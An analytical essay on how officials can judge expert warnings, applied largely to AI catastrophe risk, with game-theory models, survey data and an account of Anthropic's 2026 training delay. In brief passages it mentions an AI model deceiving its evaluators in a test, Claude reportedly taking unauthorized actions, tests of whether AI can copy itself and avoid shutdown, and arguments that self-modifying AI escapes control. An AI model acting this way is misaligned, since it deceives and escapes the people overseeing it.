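With *b* at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the policymaker responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who sees a risk of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Experts who see more than 0.3 prefer to say "high" and those who see less prefer to say "low", so nobody gains by using the wrong word. But experts report risks of 0.35 and 0.95 with the same word, "high". The policymaker responds to both with 0.65, which is nearly twice what the smaller risk warrants and about two-thirds of what the larger one does.

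The words in a warning are only labels. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work just as well.

Giving the expert more messages to choose from would not help. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, shows that each range of risks must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 0.1, three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. Three messages can be believable only if *b* is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. When *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0 and the expert would always say "high", so the policymaker learns nothing and responds with 0.5 every time.

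The expert loses from this too. When the policymaker knows only that the risk lies in a range of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12. With *b* at 0.1, the policymaker's expected loss is (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or about 0.031. The expert's is higher by *b*², at about 0.041. If the expert could commit to telling the truth, every response would be only 0.1 weaker than the expert wanted, and the expert's loss would fall to 0.01, about a quarter as much. But the expert cannot make that promise believable, because an expert who had just seen a risk of 0.35 would want to report a slightly higher figure.

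| Extra response the expert wants (*b*) | Believable messages | Policymaker's loss | Expert's loss | Expert's loss if bound to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

Even these figures assume that experts and policymakers make the best of their situation. If policymakers ignore all warnings, experts have no reason to word them carefully. Policymakers are then right to ignore the careless warnings that result, so neither side can fix the problem alone.

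### Inflated language

Real warnings have literal meanings, and people usually have some reason not to overstate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three such reasons: possible penalties, the effort of falsifying data, and a dislike of lying. The paper's model includes a lying cost that grows with the distance between the claim and the truth. In this model, almost everyone overstates the risk, and listeners adjust for the exaggeration.

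Suppose *b* is still 0.1, and an expert minds a misstatement of a given size as much as a wrong response of that size. An expert who sees a risk of 0.35 will then say about 0.45, and the policymaker will correct for the exaggeration and respond with 0.35, so the expert gains nothing by lying. But an expert who honestly says 0.35 will get the same correction, and a response of only about 0.25. If experts minded misstatements half as much, they would overstate the risk by nearly twice as much.

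Experts also cannot claim a risk above the maximum of 1. In this example, every expert who sees a risk above about 0.86 therefore claims 1, and the policymaker responds to all of them with 0.93. This is still much better than cheap talk, because the policymaker can now tell a risk of 0.35 from one of 0.95. Policymakers therefore benefit when experts find it embarrassing to be caught overstating. People may also be more truthful than the cheap-talk model predicts. Kartik notes that experiments have often found this.

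Listeners can correct accurately for exaggeration only if they know how much to subtract. Stock analysts tend to recommend shares of companies their firms do business with. Large investors appear to allow for this, while small investors are more likely to take the advice at face value. If ministers discount warnings and voters do not, an expert addressing both at once cannot give a number that both will interpret correctly.

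### Uncertain motives, reputation and second opinions

Policymakers often don't know whether an expert has anything to gain from exaggerating. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any such doubt prevents listeners from learning everything an honest analyst knows. Under some conditions, honest analysts can convince investors of bad news about a company, but they can never fully convince them of good news, because a biased analyst would report good news too. When experts warn about risks, any bias is usually towards alarm, so an honest expert can reassure people more easily than alarm them.

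A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose honest experts report the risk exactly, but a share *q* of the speakers are campaigners who want the strongest possible response whatever the facts. If any claim got a stronger response than the others, the campaigners would all make that claim, and policymakers would trust it less. The campaigners therefore spread out over the higher claims until all of these get the same response, *c*. That response must equal the average risk among everyone who makes a claim above *c*:

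*c* = [(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*²)/2 + *q*/2] / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) + *q*], which gives *c* = 1/(1 + √*q*).

If one speaker in ten is a campaigner, the strongest response is 0.76. An honest expert who sees a risk of 0.35 still gets a response of 0.35, but one who sees a risk of 0.95 gets only 0.76. A few campaigners can therefore reduce the response to the most serious honest warnings by a fifth without affecting the response to mild ones.

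*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models advisers with unknown motives who earn trust by repeatedly giving accurate and useful information, but it also describes situations in which an adviser benefits from using that trust to deceive. Suppose an adviser gains one unit a year from being trusted and expects to work for ten more years. The adviser would risk this for a lie worth fifteen units but not for one worth five. A warning of catastrophe may be worth a great deal to the person who gives it, and if it is false, nobody may find out until that person has retired. An accurate record on small matters is therefore weaker evidence about such a warning than it may seem.

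Policymakers can also consult a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, a longer debate with a chance to reply can bring out the whole truth. A minister who has heard from one campaign group should therefore hear next from its opponents rather than its allies. But the model assumes that both experts know the same facts. Real experts know different things, so a second adviser with the same bias may still add something.

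### Credibility across cause areas

These models suggest that exaggeration in one cause area, such as pandemics, can damage the credibility of another that competes with it for money and attention, such as AI risk. However, none of the models is specifically about cause areas.

Suppose that 1% of the people who issue warnings in one field are campaigners of the kind described above, compared with 49% in another field of the same size. A policymaker who judges the fields separately will give the first field's gravest warnings a response of 0.91 and the second's a response of 0.59. A policymaker who cannot tell the fields apart will see a single group that is 25% campaigners and give the gravest warnings from both a response of 0.67. The first field therefore loses about a quarter of its influence on the most serious risks, while the second gains influence and so has less reason to improve.

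People outside these fields sometimes lump unfamiliar claims together, like the commenter who compared AGI with colonising Mars. Officials with specialist staff may do this less. Nobody seems to have measured how much distrust spreads from one field to another.

Competition for funding can also put honest fields at a disadvantage. Suppose two fields each face a risk of 0.5, but one reports 0.5 and the other reports 0.7. An official who knows that reports are inflated by 0.1 on average, but not which ones are inflated, will subtract 0.1 from both, getting 0.4 and 0.6. If funding is proportional to these estimates, the honest field gets two-thirds as much as its rival despite facing the same risk, which gives it a reason to report 0.7 the following year. A fixed budget strengthens the incentive to exaggerate, because more money for one field means less for another.

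Comparisons may be more credible than absolute claims. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't mind which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an adviser who wants more spent on catastrophic risks but has no favourite could credibly say whether pandemics or AI deserve more attention, while a specialist in either could not. Wolitzky warns that this result may be fragile, since even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller says.

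### Where the models fit badly

Unlike the expert in the model, experts on distant technologies do not know the true risk, and they disagree widely about it. Policymakers do not learn the true risk afterwards either, so they cannot work out how much experts usually overstate it. Policymakers who assume too much exaggeration will keep responding too weakly to honest experts, with nothing to correct them until the harm occurs.

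Exaggeration also does less damage when a decision is closer to a yes or a no, as many are, than to a point on a scale, which responses rarely are. Suppose a measure is worth taking when the risk is above 0.5, and an expert with *b* at 0.1 recommends it whenever the risk is above 0.4. A policymaker who hears "act" will infer an average risk of 0.7 and should act. Acting is a mistake only when the risk is between 0.4 and 0.5, or one time in ten. Such advice is useless only if the expert would recommend the measure whatever the risk, so officials could usefully ask what evidence would lead the expert to advise against it.

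In the model, the policymaker's preferred response is correct by definition and the expert's is too strong. In practice, a minister who ignores everything after the next election may be the one who is wrong. But a minister who expects experts to exaggerate will discount their warnings, including the honest ones, however good the reason for exaggerating. This weakens the case some people would make for exaggeration as a way to correct for politicians' short-sightedness.

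### Evidence that officials can check

Policymakers can reduce this problem by relying less on anyone's word. Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models by Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. In these models, a policymaker can learn the true risk even from a biased expert. Suppose an expert who wants a strong response can prove how high a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policymaker who hears nothing might first assume an average risk of 0.5, so every expert with proof of a higher risk would show it. The policymaker would then infer from silence that the risk is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so experts with proof of a risk above 0.25 would also show it. The same reasoning continues until silence means that there is almost no risk.

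When an expert offers no proof, a policymaker can't conclude much if they don't know whether the expert has any. This is the normal situation with distant harms. An AI company can show a regulator a test in which its model deceived the people evaluating it, but it can't show the future catastrophe that the result is supposed to be evidence for. If the company shows no such test, the regulator learns little, because the company may not have run one.

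Partial evidence still helps a good deal. If an expert can prove that a risk lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the policymaker's average loss falls from 0.031 with cheap talk alone to 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, even if nothing else the expert says is believable. But someone has to make it hard to lie about the evidence. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Anthropic's comparison of outside monitoring of its work to bank supervision, because bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them.

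### Giving up shares

The other way to make an honest warning credible is a costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the warning. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if they learned nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees easier to get. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes such signals from burning money, which costs everyone the same. An act separates sincere warners from the rest only if being believed is enough to make it worthwhile for a sincere person but not for an insincere one.

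People seem to prefer free messages when they can use them. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), participants could send free messages, burn money or do both. They mostly relied on messages, and burned money to add credibility only when their interests were further from the listener's. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted their behaviour best.

Researchers who leave AI companies sometimes give up a lot of money. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares, and Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Giving up shares should be easier for someone who thinks the company is endangering everyone, and who may not want to profit from that, than for someone who sees the shares only as money. Fame and donations can make up for some of the loss, but few researchers could count on getting $2 million that way.

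Suppose an official is 50% sure that a researcher is sincere. If 20% of sincere critics would give up that much money, compared with 1% of insincere ones, the sacrifice raises the official's confidence to 95%. But a sincere researcher can still be wrong about the danger, and people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false. If the company attracts worried people, even certainty about the researcher's sincerity would raise the official's estimate of the probability of a grave risk to only 7.3%, as in the earlier example.

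The signal is also available only to people with something to give up. An academic with no shares in an AI company may be just as sincere but cannot show it this way.

### Would a frightened person keep building?

Senator Rick Scott's objection, that frightened people would stop building AI, treats a developer's failure to make that sacrifice as evidence that its warnings are insincere. How much this evidence matters depends on how many sincere developers would stop. Suppose again that an official is 50% sure that a developer is sincere, and that insincere developers never stop. If 90% of sincere developers would stop, seeing this one continue lowers the official's confidence to 9%. If only 10% would stop, it lowers it to 47%.

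Dario Amodei has tried to explain why someone worried about AI would keep building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added that the danger depends on how developers build it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if only careless companies build AI, and at 15% if their own company joins in, has a reason to join.

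Amodei's argument answers Scott's objection in principle, and some sincere people do stay, as Hubinger did. But an insincere developer could give the same explanation, so it doesn't show that Amodei means it. Karpf proposed a less demanding test, noting that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's sale of shares to the public. But Amodei's argument can be used to excuse almost anything short of stopping, including the IPO, because a company that wants to stay ahead of careless rivals needs money.

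### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay, which might count as a costly signal, was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

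Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity than one that follows a scandal, because a company that cared only about its reputation might also stop work after a scandal. By November, however, Anthropic was also under pressure from Congress. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy earlier in the year, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) connected that decision with the incidents in its title.

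The six-week delay may have done little to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay stops one training run but not Anthropic's other research. Lifland thought the model probably underestimated the effect slightly.

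Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A delay could lose a company a lot of business without making the world much safer, and only the company's loss matters as a signal of sincerity. But Anthropic may lose little too if its research continues and it soon catches up. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement, but even an insincere company would take a step that raised its share price. If 50% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would have announced such a delay, an official who was 50% confident in Anthropic's sincerity beforehand should be only about 63% confident afterward.

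Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland was more positive. In the group's model, keeping to the waiting period as AI took over more of the research delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic can end an experiment at any time, so it gives up less by announcing one than by making a binding commitment.

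Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training run would have started in November. Companies postpone projects for many reasons, and a company that was already behind schedule could describe the delay as caution without giving anything up. When Anthropic proposed a worldwide slowdown, it said that the leading companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's own delay would be a stronger signal if outsiders could confirm the original schedule and how much computing power the company left unused.

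## Judging between experts when one cannot judge the science

A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn of a danger is probably sincere, but equally sincere researchers may see no danger. An official who cannot follow the technical argument still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in their opinion to use it, and has to choose between two people who both claim to know.

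### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Outsiders cannot check most of the claims in experts' arguments. But a minister can notice that one expert answers objections while the other only repeats the original claim, and Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more. This evidence misleads when the weaker scientist is better at debating. An expert may reply smoothly because of practice on television, and an honest expert may hesitate because the question is hard.

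Credentials record what other experts thought of someone's competence. They help rule out quacks, but in most disputes that reach a minister, both sides have them. They also apply only to the subject in which the person earned them.

Interests are easier for an outsider to assess. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 5% of the studies funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by non-profits. An interest weakens testimony without refuting it, as the earlier arithmetic showed. If everyone in a field has the same bias, comparing experts will not reveal it.

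Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still check whether it happens. But a track record requires many predictions that outsiders can check, and nobody can build one by predicting a catastrophe that would happen only once.

### When ten experts count as one

The number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert would call a technology dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is not. An official who initially puts the chance of danger at 50% should raise it to 80% after hearing this expert call the technology dangerous. If nine more experts of the same quality study the question separately and all agree, the odds that it is dangerous rise to about a million to one.

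Now suppose the other nine repeat whatever the first one says. They would have agreed whether the first expert was right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the official should stay at 80%. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

Most experts fall somewhere between copying and judging independently. If each of the other nine copies the first expert nine times in ten and otherwise judges independently, each would agree with the first 98% of the time when the first is right and 92% of the time when the first is wrong. If all nine agree, the official's estimate that the first expert is right rises only from 80% to 88%, less than it would if a single independent expert agreed. But a follower who dissents must have looked into the question, so the dissent counts as much as an independent expert's. If eight of the nine agree and one does not, the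 estimate falls to 62%.

Experts can also lack independence without copying anyone. Ten doctors who examine the same blurred scan may all make the same mistake. Agreement among followers can still be evidence about the person they follow. If nine competent engineers each decide to trust a tenth about dams, an official learns that the tenth is probably good, but learns nothing more about the dam in question.

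### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about lay judgement. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that ordinary citizens with web access can work out which scientists to trust, and used climate change as the example.

Anderson's citizen first checks how expert each person is, ranking laypeople lowest, then scientists in other fields, then active researchers in the relevant field, and its leaders highest. The citizen next checks for honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents all count against a scientist. The third check is for what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, a willingness to answer to other experts. Scientists fail it if they avoid peer review, keep repeating claims after others have refuted them, or promote crackpot theories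 on other subjects. Finally, the citizen checks whether the scientists who pass agree with one another, and accepts their view if they do.

One objection is that people can fake the signs of expertise. Neil Levy (2019), in *Due Deference to Denialism*, calls the result epistemic pollution. Journals that will publish anything for a fee look much like real ones, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative advocacy group, is easy to mistake for the far larger American Academy of Pediatrics.

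People may also apply the criteria selectively. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials and varied only the scientists' conclusions. When a scientist called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. Participants had the information that Anderson's method requires, but they judged the scientist's credentials by whether they agreed with his conclusion.

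Third, the method needs a recognised field with recognised leaders. Climate science is such a field, but there is no established science of AI catastrophe.

### The tests applied to AI risk

The credentials test does not settle the disagreement about AI. Hinton and Bengio, who are worried, shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who is not, and all three belong at the top of Anderson's scale. They won it for work on neural networks, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how governments, armies and companies would behave.

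Anderson's preference for peer review doesn't help much either. Much of the case for worrying about AI first appeared in books and blog posts, which would count against it. But AI companies also publish many of their most important technical results on their own websites.

Experts on both sides have financial interests, since LeCun runs an AI company and many of the people giving warnings own shares in AI companies. The worried experts have a better record of predicting the pace of AI progress, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how much they worried about long-term risks.

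The remaining test is whether experts agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. But they work at a small number of firms and see much of the same evidence, so an official should not treat their signatures as 1,171 independent opinions. The statement also asks for the *ability* to slow down, which someone might want without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

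Individual testimony has a similar limitation. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, filmed current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who insisted that their fears were not marketing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Palisade wants to raise the alarm and chose whom to film, so the videos cannot show how common such views are.

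### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach people who would never sign a statement. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The project asks almost the same questions each time, and the 2,778 researchers who responded in 2023 differed widely in their answers.

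*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,704 responses to a question about the long-run effects on humanity if unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible effects.

| Overall effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people soon living far better lives | 10% | 23% |
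| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome is nearly twice the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The field therefore does not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

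Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for the general version and for one limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for one limited to catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the mismatch suggests that the estimates are rough. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

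### Who answers, and what they hear

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that a 2023 survey of AI researchers may have been biased towards alarm. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that this had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, but respondents who had studied in Asia were more worried than average, so more responses from that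 group would have raised the estimates.

The best evidence against self-selection comes from the researchers who had thought least about the subject. Those who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People with a strong fear of AI are unlikely to be in that group, so they cannot explain the overall median. But someone who has barely considered a question may say 5% because it sounds suitably small. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at around 2% when asked for a percentage, but at less than one in a million when asked for odds and given examples of rare events for comparison.

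*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used a different question and got an answer that sounds very different. In mid-2024, the researchers surveyed 4,260 people who had written papers on AI and related subjects. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched the risks.

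O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for probabilities of extinction hides the variety of researchers' concerns. They present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term and speculative dangers. But the two surveys are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread misinformation could easily name misinformation as the greater worry. The 3% shows which danger comes to mind first, and an official would be wrong to use it to estimate how many researchers think extinction is a real possibility.

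Self-selection could affect this survey even more. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%.

Researchers may agree more about policy than about probabilities. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can want that because they worry about job losses or concentrated power, without expecting AI to kill anyone.

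### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

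The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. A third said the same of the AI alignment problem, the more basic question of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

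Field suggests that better communication should start with these concepts. That would help if ignorance explains the lack of concern, but the cause may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group could call the other uninformed. With a 10% response rate and only about ten safety researchers in the sample, the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

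Some of the disagreement was milder than the two clusters suggest. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where experts' arguments conflict. They took Lex Fridman podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026 and used several language models to break the guests' views on AI into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory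 conclusions.

In each pair, they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all their other differences. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
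| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, with good systems blocking attacks by bad ones, as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks a system that can modify itself will eventually escape any control, and that people will then get no second chance.

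Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and they may not state their real motives. Language models also made the final judgements about where the speakers disagreed. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and both accepted 196 without reservation, but that shows only that the models had summarised the speakers accurately. Even so, the pattern suggests that officials will struggle to settle the dispute by checking facts, because more of the disagreement is about what AI will do and what would follow than about facts they can check.

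### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about forecasts would come closer together if they talked for long enough (Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 22 participants were split evenly between people worried about AI, all of them specialists, and sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and trying to explain each other's views.

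Over two months of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group still thought the catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers weighted each possible answer by its probability and calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

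The two groups differed mainly about later decades. The sceptics thought that change would be slower and that people would have time to respond. Both groups expected fairly similar things over the next few years, so events in those years could do little to show which of them was right. This is a problem for the case for waiting, which assumed that research would settle whether the danger was real before the harm occurred.

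The groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. An official who hears that sceptics put the risk at 0.12% could easily conclude that they think AI is safe, when many of them think the danger is further off.

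### Manufactured doubt

Experts can also appear to disagree more than they do because someone has paid to create that impression. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described the best-known case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). By the end of 1953, researchers had found that lung cancer patients were far more likely than other patients to be smokers, and that tobacco tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. That December, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York and decided to fund research and tell the public that it was still unclear whether smoking caused cancer.

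Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was real, but it often concerned causes of disease other than smoking. A tobacco executive explained the strategy in a 1969 memo, writing, "Doubt is our product." In 1979 the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds hired Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, to help it distribute $45 million for medical research.

Goldman's tests would have helped a minister here. The companies had an obvious interest, and Seitz was an eminent physicist with no background in cancer research. But the most useful evidence was that other experts agreed after doing different kinds of work. Surveys of patients, long-term studies of healthy people and experiments on animals have different weaknesses, so they were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking caused lung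 cancer, a politician who didn't understand the statistics could still compare the industry's few experts with nearly everyone who had studied the subject.

It mattered which experts a politician asked. According to the historian Robert Proctor, only about a third of American doctors in a 1960 poll considered the case against cigarettes proven. Most doctors did not research cancer, and many of them smoked.

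No such consensus exists on AI catastrophe. The nearest thing to one is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Hinton and many other researchers signed in 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but gives no probability. Fisher and Severini note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded by saying that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, as if they all agreed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that its contributors still disagreed about the technology's risks.

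The doubts about AI catastrophe also differ from those about tobacco in that they appear in surveys that no AI company ran, and some come from academics who are otherwise severe critics of the industry. Cancer researchers could count people who had already died, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes. A campaigner who claims a consensus is therefore exaggerating, and an official who checks will have reason to distrust the rest of the warning.

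The choice of which experts to hear can make their disagreement look larger than it is. A television producer who wants a debate might invite Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at roughly zero. Viewers would see a field split between two extremes, although many of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys give answers in between. Officials who hear from one expert on each side have the same problem, and would learn more from how a large number of experts answered the same question.

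### What officials do with evidence

All of this assumes that officials change their minds when they receive good evidence. The most encouraging evidence that they do comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021), which reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies of policies for young children. The officials were willing to give up tickets for a prize draw to get the results, and they changed their estimates of the policies' effects after seeing them. They rightly valued large studies more than small ones, but didn't care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

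In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to increase tax payments. More than a year later, they checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Learning about the research had raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

So officials can learn from research and act on it. But a reminder letter costs little, brings in money within months and has worked in trials elsewhere. Acting on a warning about a distant technology usually has none of these advantages, and the session did not lead most of the informed mayors to adopt even the letter.

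In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville report two biases in how officials learn. At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they asked policymakers, aid staff and researchers to estimate the effects of development programmes, then showed them evidence and asked again. People changed their estimates more when results exceeded their expectations than when results fell short. They also paid too little attention to the margin of error, so an imprecise result moved them nearly as much as a precise one.

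If an official's estimate moves one point in response to good news but only half a point in response to equally strong bad news, a balanced series of studies will leave the official too optimistic. Nobody has shown that this happens with warnings about technology. If it does, officials will learn more from reassuring experts than from worried ones, even when they don't doubt the worried experts' motives. An official who neglects uncertainty could err in either direction, by treating the 5% median from a survey as a measurement or by dismissing it as firmly as if the sceptics' 0.12% were a measurement.

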